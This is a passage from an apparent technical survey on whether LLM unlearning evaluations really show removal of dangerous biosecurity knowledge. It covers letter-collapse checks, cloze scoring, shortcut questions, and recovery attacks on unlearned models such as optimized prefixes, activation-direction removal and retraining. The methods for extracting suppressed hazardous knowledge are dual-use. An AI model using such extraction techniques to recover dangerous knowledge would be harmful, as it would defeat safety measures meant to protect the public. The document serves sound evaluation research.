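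Corrections for bias affect the two factors differently. When Ok and colleagues applied PriDe to tests with at least three options, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping but 2.7% started. PriDe mostly made the flipping answers less concentrated. Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and started only 0.9%. But about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping ended up with a wrong answer, so a lower flip rate doesn't prove that a model knows more. Majority voting always brings the flip rate to zero, because it returns one option per question whatever the order.

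These comparisons assume that a model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. That holds for letter scoring, but not always for written replies. On a set of MMLU questions, GPT-6 Luna changed 21.0% of its answers when Ok and colleagues reordered the options, and 16.8% when they asked the same question again unchanged.

### Keeping only questions answered correctly in every order

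*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* uses reordering to choose its test questions. The study's method finds biology-related features in a model's activations and sets them to negative values. To be sure that the model had known the answers before this change, the researchers kept only the questions that the base model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options.

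In the original order, gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions correctly, but it answered only 172 correctly in all 24 orders. Random guessing cannot explain those 172, since a guesser would pass a given question about once in 280 trillion attempts. A letter preference cannot explain them either, because a model that always answers A is right in exactly six of the 24 orders.

Passing still does not prove that the model knows biology, since 39 of the 172 supposedly known answers also passed with the question deleted. If the standard is 20 correct orders out of 24, 72 (42%) pass without the question. A better filter would also run the options alone through the same 24 orders and drop whatever passes, which would take twice as many runs.

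The filter also changes what a low score means. The base model scores 100% on these questions by construction, so any disturbance can only lower the score. The result applies only to the questions the base model answered most reliably, which may be the hardest to unlearn.

The researchers suggest that a perfectly unlearned model should be right in at most six of the 24 orders. They expect the model to guess and give inconsistent answers if unlearning destroys the knowledge, and to be consistently wrong if unlearning replaces it with something false. A model that has collapsed onto one letter also meets this standard, because it is right in exactly six orders on every question.

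Collapse is a real possibility for one of their models, gemma-2b-it, which answered A on 62% of questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. Published figures for letter choice by unlearned models on four-option tests are rare, and this one shows a change from the base model. However, it covers only one of the four letters and does not show whether the model favoured the letter A or the first position. The model gave another answer on 38% of questions, so any collapse was far from complete.

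### Putting correct answers where the model rarely looks

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) argue in *SCOPE* that plain randomization is not enough. Their test measures the model's position preference, then places the correct answers to counter it.

To measure the preference, they ask the model to pick one of several meaningless strings of letters, 1,000 times over. Let $p_i$ be the share of picks that go to position $i$ among $n$ positions. They then put the correct answer in position $i$ with a probability $q_i$ proportional to $1/p_i$, so that it seldom stands where the model likes to look. A model that answered purely by position would score

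$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

If a model picks the first of four positions 70% of the time and each other position 10% of the time, the correct answer would come first on only 4.5% of questions and in each other position on 31.8%. The model would score 12.7% from this preference alone, compared with 25% under a plain shuffle. As the share of answers in its preferred position approaches 100%, its score approaches zero.

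Jeong and colleagues' case against plain shuffling rests on experiments with Claude 3 Haiku and MMLU. They measured how far the model's choices were from an even spread by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfectly even one:

| Version of the test | Divergence from even choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0191 | 67.6% |
| Labels removed | 0.0101 | 67.1% |
| Options shuffled | 0.0033 | 64.6% |
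| Both | 0.0018 | 23.8% |

They conclude that shuffling reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining divergence of 0.0033 is weak evidence of bias, however, because the MMLU set they published with their code has 500 questions, and a model with no letter preference would average about 0.003 by chance on a set that size. The starting value may also overstate the bias, since a model that answers correctly reproduces any unevenness in the answer key.

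They attribute the fall to 23.8% to the loss of shortcuts based on labels and order. This is hard to believe because the model still scored above 64% when they removed only one of these shortcuts. An error in matching the replies to the unlabelled, shuffled options seems more likely.

The better evidence comes from moving the correct answers to the positions Claude 3 Haiku chose least often. Its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, so position clearly affected the score. A random shuffle could not produce such a large bias across a long test, but position would still affect the model's answers to individual questions.

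SCOPE has three drawbacks for evaluating unlearning. A collapsed model would score near zero, which a reader could mistake for thorough unlearning. SCOPE also measures preferences on meaningless prompts, so it could miss the bias of a model that collapses only on the forbidden subject. It would then place the answers almost evenly, and the collapsed model would score 25% again. Comparing a base model with its unlearned version is also awkward, because SCOPE would give each a different test.

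### Shuffling the answer key

A permutation test also involves shuffling, but it leaves the prompts alone and needs no further runs of the model. The evaluator keeps the recorded answers, shuffles the list of correct letters across the questions, and calculates accuracy against the shuffled key. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a null distribution, the range of scores that these answers would get if they had no connection with the questions. The p-value is the share of shuffled keys that give a score at least as high as the real one. (The usual formula adds one to both counts, so the result is never exactly zero.)

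Reordering the options tests whether the model's choice follows the content of an answer, while shuffling the answer key tests whether its score is higher than its preference for certain letters would produce by chance.

A score of 25% is the wrong baseline when a model prefers one letter and the answer key is uneven. In the invented test of 1,200 questions, the null distribution for the model that answers C 70% of the time is centred on 26.5%, the figure from the accuracy formula, and the model would score between about 24.5% and 28.5% on 95% of shuffled keys. The permutation test therefore shows that a score of 28% is unremarkable for this model. A reader who compared it with a fair guesser might suspect some remaining knowledge, because the range expected of a fair guesser ends at 27.45%.

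For a model that always gives the same letter, every shuffled key produces the same score and the p-value is 1, so this test is no more informative than the chi-square test. A low p-value shows only that answers and questions are connected. A model that picked "All of the above" whenever it appeared could get a low p-value without any knowledge of the subject.

### Where the correct answer ranks

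The checks so far have used only the model's top choice or its corrected scores. Ranking all four options can reveal knowledge that the top choice doesn't show. Scholten and colleagues, for example, recovered answers by picking the option with the lowest score. That rule would recover every answer if the correct option always ranked last. If the model has completely forgotten the material, the correct option should hold each rank about a quarter of the time.

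In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. They first trained the model on a benchmark of invented people with photographs and biographies. They then used their own method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), to make it unlearn 5% of the material. FASD uses a loss like NPO's to make the words of the forgotten answers less probable. It also trains the model to respond like a frozen copy of itself instructed to say it does not know the person.

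They tested the unlearned model on 120 questions about the people it had been trained to forget, first normally and then with an instruction to output exactly one letter, so that it could not lower its score by refusing. For comparison, they left the original model's weights unchanged and either told it to answer "I don't know" or steered its activations towards refusal.

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Replied "I don't know" | Accuracy when it had to choose |
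|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.67% | 0% | 64.17% |
| Told to say "I don't know" | 0.00% | 100% | 43.33% |
| Steered towards refusal | 0.00% | 92.50% | 45.83% |
| FASD | 5.00% | 70.00% | 15.83% |

The two controls scored 43% and 46% under forced choice, which shows how much of the knowledge was still available, although their ordinary accuracy makes them look even more unlearned than FASD.

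FASD's 15.83%, or 19 questions out of 120, is suspicious for the opposite reason. A fair guesser would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so the model might have been avoiding the correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked the four options by their letter scores:

| Rank of the correct answer | Before unlearning | After FASD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most probable) | 64.17% | 15.83% |
| 2 | 25.83% | 30.00% |
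| 3 | 9.17% | 30.00% |
| 4 (least probable) | 0.83% | 24.17% |

The correct answer was not concentrated in last place. A chi-square test against equal shares gives p = 0.091, so the uneven split across the four ranks could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tested how often an attacker would be right by always choosing the option at a fixed rank. The best such rule gets 30.0%. After correcting for picking that rule once the results were known, they report p = 0.473, so chance alone would do at least as well nearly half the time. Discarding the model's top choice and guessing among the other three options would get about 28%.

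Chen and colleagues also tested the four cyclic orders of the options, which gave a position-balanced accuracy of 27.71%. Removing each label's average score gave 30.00%, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in eight. They conclude that FASD removed the model's preference for the correct answer without reversing it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of tests suggests. With 120 questions, a model guessing at random can score anywhere from about 17% to 33%. A model that still knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would average 32.5%, and this test would fail to detect that knowledge about half the time. So although the researchers did not detect a usable signal (p = 0.473), a modest one could still exist.

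The balanced result corresponds to 133 correct answers out of 480. The original order, one of the four, accounts for 19 of them if Chen and colleagues scored it the same way. That leaves 114 out of 360, or 31.7%, for the other three, so the model apparently did twice as well when the options moved. A letter preference combined with an uneven key could cause this gap, but so could suppression that works best in the original order. Overall, the model got only 13 more answers right than expected by chance. Whether that is more than luck depends on how the answers cluster by question, because a model that picked the same letter for a question in all four orders would get exactly 120 right.

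An even spread of ranks could also come from collapse. If a model always ranked the letters A, B, C, D in that order, the correct answer would rank first whenever it was A, second whenever it was B, and so on. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, each rank would get 25%, and position-balanced accuracy would also be 25%. The flip rate and letter counts for the same 120 questions would help to rule out collapse.

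Chen and colleagues tested their own method, FASD, and compared its ranks only with the original model's. Their other results also make it less convincing that FASD removed knowledge. Without the part that teaches refusal, accuracy under forced choice was 58.33%, close to the 64.17% before unlearning. The part meant to suppress knowledge therefore did little by itself, and the low score appeared only when they combined it with refusal training.

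The other result comes from a separate test set with reworded questions and altered photographs of the same forgotten people. On this set, FASD's ordinary accuracy was 40.00%, down from 60.83% before unlearning but still well above chance, even though the model was free to refuse. The model had apparently retained some of what it learned about these people, which a test on the original questions and photographs did not reveal.

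## Scoring the answer text instead of the letter

A model that always answers D scores 25% because the test accepts a bare letter as an answer. Evaluators can keep letter preference from affecting the score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, or by having the model write an answer and grading that. Both methods have their own weaknesses, and the same model can seem to have forgotten a subject under one scoring method but not another.

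### Three procedures on one question

Suppose the question is "What does the heart do?" and the options are A. Digests food, B. Pumps blood through the body, C. Filters urine and D. Stores bile.

In text scoring with the options shown, the model receives the same prompt as in letter scoring, including the lettered list. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text after "Answer:" and takes the most probable option. The model no longer has to produce a letter, but the prompt still contains the letters and presents the options in order. A model that tends to repeat the last item in a list could therefore favour "Stores bile" because it comes last.

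In cloze scoring, the model never sees the list. It receives only this:

```
Question: What does the heart do?
Answer:
```

The evaluator runs the model four times, each time with a different option after "Answer:", and again takes the most probable wording.

In free generation, the model writes its own reply, and a person, a matching rule or another language model marks it against the key. The reply "It circulates blood" should count as correct although it shares only one word with option B, so the score depends on the marker as well as the model. The chance level also drops close to 0% unless the prompt lists the options, because a guess made without seeing them is almost never right.

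Letter and position preferences cannot affect a cloze score, because the model processes each of the four options in a separate run, and no run contains an answer letter. Shuffling the options is therefore unnecessary. A model that knew the subject but had collapsed onto D would score 25% under letter scoring and about as well as the base model under cloze scoring.

But cloze scoring, like letter scoring, always records an answer. If unlearning has made a model produce gibberish whenever biology comes up, all four answers may be extremely improbable, and the least improbable one still counts as its choice. After RMU, the question alone may trigger this disruption. A low cloze score therefore can't come from a letter preference, but it could still come from other damage.

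### Correcting for length

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each of these is below 1, so long options tend to lose to short ones. The usual correction is to average over the tokens. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, score an option $a$ after a question $q$ by

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

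where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the option and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. The list of options does not appear in the formula, so this is cloze scoring.

The correction can change the winner. Here are invented figures for the heart question, counting each word as one token:

| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests food | 2 | −7.0 | −3.5 |
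| Pumps blood through the body | 5 | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| Filters urine | 2 | −8.0 | −4.0 |
| Stores bile | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 |

"Stores bile" has the highest total score, and the model assigns it about four and a half times the probability of the correct answer. But "Pumps blood through the body" has the highest average score by a wide margin.

Averaging can also overcorrect by favoring longer options. Suppose the test's author had written the last option as "Stores bile until the body needs it". The five extra words are easy to predict after "Stores bile", so they might add only −0.3 each. The total drops to −7.5, but the average over seven tokens rises to about −1.07, and the wrong option now beats the correct one even though the model's knowledge of the heart hasn't changed. On a test where the correct option is often the longest, this effect could lift a model above chance without any knowledge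 of the subject.

Familiar phrasing causes a similar problem, because some wordings are probable after almost any question. Evaluators can check for this by scoring the four options again after a prompt that contains no question. If the same option scores highest both times, the question had little effect on the choice.

A correct answer can also score lower than a wrong one because there are many ways to say it. Suppose a model gives the right idea 60% of its probability, split equally among four wordings. If only one of those wordings is on the test, it gets 15%. A wrong idea with 20% and a single usual wording would then score higher, although the model gives the right idea three times as much probability. Letter scoring does not have this problem, because all the wordings of an idea correspond to the same letter.

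### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

Cloze scoring removes letter preference and also the advantage of comparing the options with each other. That advantage matters on WMDP, where the options often reveal the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biosecurity questions, slightly more than the 42% in the sparse-autoencoder study.

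To find the questions with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the options without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent guessers would all be right on about 20. The researchers classed these as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

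Seeing the test during training is unlikely to be the general reason that models do well without the question. Llama 3.3 70B did best of the three, and its reported training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP was released. A more serious worry is that some of the 405 questions may test real knowledge even without the question. A biologist shown four statements about a virus, only one of them true, can pick out the true one from the statements alone.

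The remaining 868 questions still contain some shortcuts. Subtracting the 405 from each model's correct answers leaves accuracies of 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on this robust subset, even though the models were not shown the questions. The lowest accuracy is consistent with chance, but the highest is not.

The cloze version of the test has 1,076 questions. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to find 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those that offer "Both A and C" or ask which of the following is best.

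### What models that never learned the material score

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models are close to what Liu and colleagues lacked, a model that had never seen the forget set. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter was the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some of them.

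| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |

(The figures for the robust subset differ by up to 0.7 points between the paper's tables.)

The filtered models score about 40% on the full multiple-choice test. This is the best available evidence that ignorance of the forbidden material does not bring a model down to 25%. Zephyr-7B is a different model, but its lower score of 31.2% after RMU suggests that RMU removed or damaged more than the dangerous knowledge. Even on the robust subset, the filtered models score more than five standard errors above chance. They may be using the remaining shortcuts, general biology that the filter let through, or both.

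The same models score at chance on the cloze version. Random guessing on its 1,076 questions would usually score between 22.4% and 27.6%, and both filtered models fall in that range, as do two more that O'Brien and colleagues trained with other combinations of the filters. Long options do not seem to lift a model that lacks the knowledge above chance here, so 25% is a much more sensible target for unlearning under cloze scoring than under letter scoring.

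The difference is not fully explained by cloze scoring being less sensitive, though it may be, since even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance on it. On the robust subset, the strongly filtered model keeps about 53% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. If it had kept the same fraction under cloze scoring, it would have scored about 31%, roughly five standard errors above its actual score. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cloze version and the robust subset contain different questions.

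O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filter had removed so many exam-like texts that the models could not handle multiple choice. They trained two models further on 98,764 multiple-choice texts with biology removed. Accuracy on the robust subset rose from 43.55% to 45.62% for the unfiltered model and from 33.87% to 35.83% for the weakly filtered one. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

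The paper also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on forbidden text. Circuit-broken models had slightly lower multiple-choice accuracy than filtered models, which had hardly met the subject, but slightly higher cloze scores. This would be expected if part of the drop in multiple-choice accuracy came from damage to how the model chooses among options. However, the differences were small, and answer counts would be needed to show whether a letter preference was involved.

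Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar experiment with medicine as the forbidden subject. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents from the training data, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Under cloze scoring, the filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and generally matched the unfiltered model on other subjects.

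Their study also shows a practical advantage of cloze scoring. The models' accuracy on a held-out set of ordinary multiple-choice questions was 23% before any training in following instructions and 66% after training on about 122,000 examples. Until the models learned the format, letter scoring would have missed most of what they knew, whereas cloze scoring only requires a model to continue a text. For the same reason, cloze scoring is useful to an evaluator who suspects that unlearning has damaged a model's ability to use the multiple-choice format.

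After that training, Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams in the ordinary multiple-choice format. When the models wrote answers to common health questions, a language model rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times lower for correctness and four times lower for relevance and coherence. These models had never learned medicine and had not undergone unlearning. They replied to everyday requests about as well as the unfiltered model, but wrote much less coherently about medicine. Incoherent answers are therefore not proof that unlearning has damaged a model. Larger models might write more coherently about subjects they haven't learned.

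### A low starting score

A weakness of cloze scoring is that ordinary models do badly at it. O'Brien and colleagues tested several widely used open models on both versions:

| Model | Multiple choice, all questions | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 45.35% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 36.15% |

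Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 47 points above chance on multiple choice but only 21 points above on the cloze version. For Gemma-3 4B, the margin shrinks from 36 points to 11. Under cloze scoring, an unlearning method therefore has a smaller margin to reduce, and any knowledge that remains is harder to detect. If Gemma lost half of its margin, it would score about 30.6%. That is more than four standard errors above chance on all 1,076 questions, but little more than one on a test of 100 questions, where an evaluator could not tell it from complete forgetting.

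The models also rank differently on the two formats. Llama scores highest on multiple choice and Tulu-3 on the cloze version, and instruction training slightly lowers OLMo-2's multiple-choice score but raises its cloze score. A cloze score after unlearning should therefore be compared with the base model's cloze score, because comparing it with the base model's multiple-choice score would make any method look effective.

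### Letters that recover when the text does not

Researchers often attack unlearned models to see whether the knowledge comes back, and the result can depend on how the answers are scored. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models on retain-set material and then measured accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The models returned to nearly the base model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under cloze scoring, where the shortfall was clearest for NPO.

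A reader who saw only the letter scores would conclude that the knowledge had been there all along. The cloze scores leave room for another explanation, which is that retraining mainly restored the ability to choose letters, or taught the model cues that help on multiple-choice tests. (Retraining can also teach a model some of the answers, as Feng and colleagues warn.)

But the cloze scores could be the misleading ones, because after NPO a model may still identify the correct answer while giving a low probability to the words that express it. The difference between NPO and RMU is also hard to attribute to the methods themselves, because the two models may have been trained on different kinds of data. In a related retraining experiment, Feng and colleagues describe the NPO model as having unlearned from multiple-choice questions and the RMU model as having unlearned from scientific papers.

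Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they placed an optimized prefix, a string of tokens found by an automated search, in front of each question. Accuracy was 53.9% under letter scoring, but only 26.3% of the model's written answers were correct. They conclude that such a prefix may raise multiple-choice accuracy without revealing much knowledge.

These two percentages are not directly comparable. For letter scoring, 25% is the chance level. For written answers, 26.3% would be about chance if the model was shown the four options, but a strong result if it was not. A more useful comparison is with the same model's written answers before the attack, and Feng and colleagues report that the prefix improved these only a little.

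The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* help to decide between the explanations. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them by altering their internal activations, using a change tuned on 32 other questions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose surprisingly far, but cloze accuracy did not. The models' training data had contained little of the forbidden material, so the attack could hardly have uncovered hidden knowledge of it. They suggest that it taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The same could be true of some attacks on unlearned models, so a recovery that appears only when answer letters are scored is weak evidence that the knowledge survived.

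### How the ranking of methods changes

Feng and colleagues also compared the base version of Zephyr-7B with its RMU and NPO versions under three definitions of a correct answer. For each of 100 questions per subject, they looked for a short added text that would make the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was below a set length. These success rates measure how easily someone can get the right answer out of a model, rather than ordinary accuracy.

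| What counts as a correct answer (biosecurity) | RMU compared with base | NPO compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter beats the other three letters | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter beats every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes out the right answer | Lower | Higher |

The difference between the first two rows suggests format failure. Both rows concern the same letter, but in the second it must also have a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary. With the added text, the unlearned models ranked the four letters almost as well as the base model did, but they often gave a higher probability to a token that wasn't a letter.

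Judged by the written answers in the last row, RMU would seem to have worked and NPO to have made matters worse, although the two were nearly equal in the other rows. The NPO result is uncertain, however. Feng and colleagues also report how many tokens of the correct answer each token of added text produced. The median was 2.50 for the base model, 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO, so by that measure the answers were harder to extract from NPO than from the base model. The two results can both hold if NPO produced more correct answers in total but fewer of them with little added text. With 100 questions, a success rate also has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

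### Words that training never pushed down

Switching from letters to text can also hide knowledge. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models forget facts about 200 well-known people and then tested those facts in different forms. These included a direct question about which pseudonym the novelist Stephen King used, a sentence about him with a blank to fill in, a missing-word question with lettered options, and a prompt to spell out an answer one character at a time.

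They tested gradient ascent and NPO, which trained on running text about each person, and two methods that trained on questions and refusals. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer such a reply to its original answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for Llama-3 8B Instruct, in per cent:

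| Version | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.06 | 77.46 | 71.48 | 42.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.50 | 39.54 | 57.16 | 36.27 |
| NPO | 24.50 | 36.12 | 57.45 | 35.12 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.29 | 51.10 | 67.43 | 34.31 |
| DPO | 23.54 | 56.30 | 68.30 | 37.54 |

Rejection tuning cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions but by less than 6% on multiple choice. The lettered lists did not resemble the training examples from which the model had learned to refuse.

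Gradient ascent and NPO did better on multiple choice, but still much worse than on filling in blanks, even though both formats test the same facts. According to Ye and colleagues, training made the word "author" less likely in texts about Stephen King, but never the letter A, so the model could still pick the letter beside the right word. The gap was even larger on another model, Mistral-7B Instruct, where NPO cut the probability of the correct answer by 55% on blanks and by 3.5% on multiple choice.

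Some of this gap could come from how Ye and colleagues measure it. The probability of a written answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small losses compound. If each of three tokens becomes 20% less probable, the whole answer becomes 49% less probable. These happen to be almost exactly the drops for gradient ascent, 20% on multiple choice and 49% on blanks. But spelled-out answers, which have the most tokens, fell by only 15% under gradient ascent.

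Multiple choice also has a higher baseline score, since a model that knew nothing would still give the correct letter about 25% of the time. Rejection tuning removed about 9% of the base model's lead over chance, still far less than the 58% on direct questions, so the main finding holds despite both objections.

This is the reverse of answer-letter collapse, in which a model may have knowledge that its letter choices don't reveal. These models' letter choices still reflect knowledge of answers whose text has become improbable. An evaluator who scored the answer text instead of the letter, to avoid letter preference, would have overestimated how much the models had forgotten.

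Cloze scoring might be less affected than these figures suggest, because it depends only on which option is most probable. If unlearning lowers the probability of all four options by a similar factor, the correct one can still rank first. A similar drop across options seems more likely on WMDP, where all the options are usually about biology and the forget set consists of papers, than on a test where training lowered the probability of only the correct answers.

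### Marking written answers

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods under both multiple choice and free generation, using Llama-3 8B Instruct and WMDP's biosecurity questions. They graded the written answers with an entailment score, which measures how far a reply agrees with the base model's correct answer. They put worked examples in the prompt to help damaged models reply in a usable form.

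RMU and NPO could reach the same multiple-choice accuracy and still differ considerably on written answers. NPO and related methods generally had the lowest scores on both tests, which would make them the most effective at forgetting.

Gibberish gets a low entailment score, so a model that can no longer write coherently about biology scores as low as one that writes clearly but lacks the knowledge. Tests of retained abilities suggest that this kind of damage explains much of NPO's result. NPO preserved about as much as RMU on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but did much worse on tests that required the model to follow written instructions or solve arithmetic problems. When Fan and colleagues averaged the two kinds of test and weighed forgetting against retained abilities, RMU and its relatives ranked above the refusal methods, and NPO and its relatives ranked last.

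Methods that train a model to refuse did poorly on multiple choice, but their results on written answers varied much more. Among them, DPO produced the most forgetting, while staying close to the original model on the instruction and arithmetic tests. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a multiple-choice test misses most of what DPO and rejection tuning do, because both teach the model to refuse direct questions but barely change which letter it chooses. This doesn't show that DPO removed the knowledge, since the DPO model in their experiment still gave the correct letter a probability of 68%, compared with 71% before DPO.

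## Reading the checks together

Each check on a 25% score rules out only some explanations, so an evaluator has to read several checks together. Three invented models from the same base model illustrate this. Each gets 300 of 1,200 questions right on a test whose answer key uses every letter equally often.

| Measurement | Base model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order accuracy | 65.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
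| Share of answers A/B/C/D | 25/24/26/25 | 0/0/100/0 | 26/24/25/25 | 0/0/100/0 |
| Total probability of the four letters | 99% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Flip rate over four cyclic orders | 22% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Position-balanced accuracy | 65.2% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy from averaged scores | 68.0% | 58.0% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Cloze accuracy | 46.0% | 41.0% | 24.9% | 25.6% |

Model 1 answers C to everything, so its 25% is just the share of questions whose correct letter is C. With averaged scores, which cancel that preference, it gets 696 questions right (58%), while a guesser would get about 300, give or take 15. Cues in the options might explain part of the gain, but the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues reached only about 40% on WMDP. Model 1 also scores 41% under cloze scoring, where those models were at chance. By either method it keeps about three quarters of the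 base model's lead over chance, so unlearning failed, and the collapse onto C hid this in the 25% score.

Model 2 spreads its letters evenly and stays at chance throughout. Its flip rate of 98% is normal for a model that guesses evenly among the letters. It shows no sign of knowledge in its letter choices or its ranking of the answer texts. It may still know some answers, since 310 right answers from averaged scores would be compatible with knowing about 50 and guessing the rest.

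Model 3 looks exactly like Model 1 until the last two rows. Its collapse means that its test score isn't evidence of forgetting, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is still there, as an evaluator who stopped at the letter counts might conclude. Both methods that get around the letter preference find no sign of the knowledge in Model 3, so the best verdict is that the model has collapsed and, as far as these tests can tell, also lacks the knowledge. The two can easily occur together, since a harsh training run could both destroy knowledge and distort the output.

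The conclusion about Model 3 is less certain than the one about Model 2, because averaging works only if the letter scores preserve small differences between the options. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent logits near 30 only in steps of 0.125. If unlearning has pushed the logits that high, rounding could erase a weak preference for the correct option.

### What to run first and what to publish

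It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first. These are the extra costs for one model on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions:

| Check | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| Letter counts, table of correct against chosen letters, constant-letter scores | None |
| Total probability of the four letters | None if the evaluator saved the scores |
| Reading a sample of written replies | 50 to 100 |
| Three more cyclic orders, for flip rate and averaged scores | 3,819 |
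| Cloze scoring of the 1,076 suitable questions | 4,304, with short prompts |
| Options without the question | 1,273 for one order |
| Retraining, then testing again | Several training runs |

The base model needs the same checks, which doubles the compute required. Retraining takes by far the most compute. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried six learning rates on two splits of the data, which meant twelve training runs for each unlearned model.

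An evaluator who finds the knowledge can skip the remaining checks, since Model 1's averaged scores are enough to refute a claim of removal. An evaluator needs all the checks to conclude that the knowledge is gone, because any one of them might miss it.

A paper that claims unlearning should publish the following for both the base model and the unlearned model, on the forget set and the retain set:

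- the number of questions, the letter counts of the answer key, and the table of correct against chosen letters
- the exact prompt, the scoring rule, the total probability of the four letters, and the treatment of replies that name no option
- the flip rate, and accuracy from averaged scores over balanced orders
- cloze accuracy
- a random sample of written replies
- for any attack or retraining, how many examples it used and where they came from

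Feng and colleagues recommend an "injection budget", a stated limit on how much information an attack may add to the model, and a table showing how much forbidden knowledge leaks out in each answer format. Deeb and Roger also recommend that developers release the model and state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach. If releasing the model is too risky, developers could publish the raw letter scores, which are only 20,368 numbers for four letters in four orders. Readers could then still repeat most of the checks that need little computation.

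### When a rise in accuracy is not recovered knowledge

The opposite error is to treat any rise above chance as recovered knowledge. In 2026, a researcher tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B Instruct, whose base model scores 73.2% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Two of them use ILU, an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning.

The researcher tried to recover the knowledge by removing a direction from the model's activations. This direction was the average difference between the base and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text. Separately, the researcher tried fine-tuning the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that contains no biology.

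| Version | Biosecurity before | Direction removed | After mathematics training | MMLU before and after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed rise | 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
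| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed rise | 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

After removing the direction from the two RMU versions, the researcher had them write replies to questions on which their answer had changed. For RMU, 40% of these replies gave reasoning that supported the correct answer, 23% chose the correct option with text that didn't support it, and 37% were incoherent or contradicted the choice. For ILU-RMU, the shares were 47%, 10% and 43%. If coherent reasoning is the standard, accuracy alone would have overstated the recovery by about a factor of two.

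That standard is probably too strict for these models. On questions that the RMU version had answered correctly all along, 37% of replies were also contradictory, compared with about 7% for the base model. The contradictions therefore seem to come from damage to the model's writing, whether or not an answer is newly recovered. Only 63% of the replies to those questions looked genuine, so 40% is not as low as it seems. The percentages also fit small samples of about 30 replies per group, so the gap between 40% and 63% could still be due to chance.

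The clearest difference is in the correct choices that the text didn't support, which made up 23% of RMU's changed answers and none of its always-correct ones. Some recovered points are probably lucky guesses or answers based on cues, and reading the replies helps find them.

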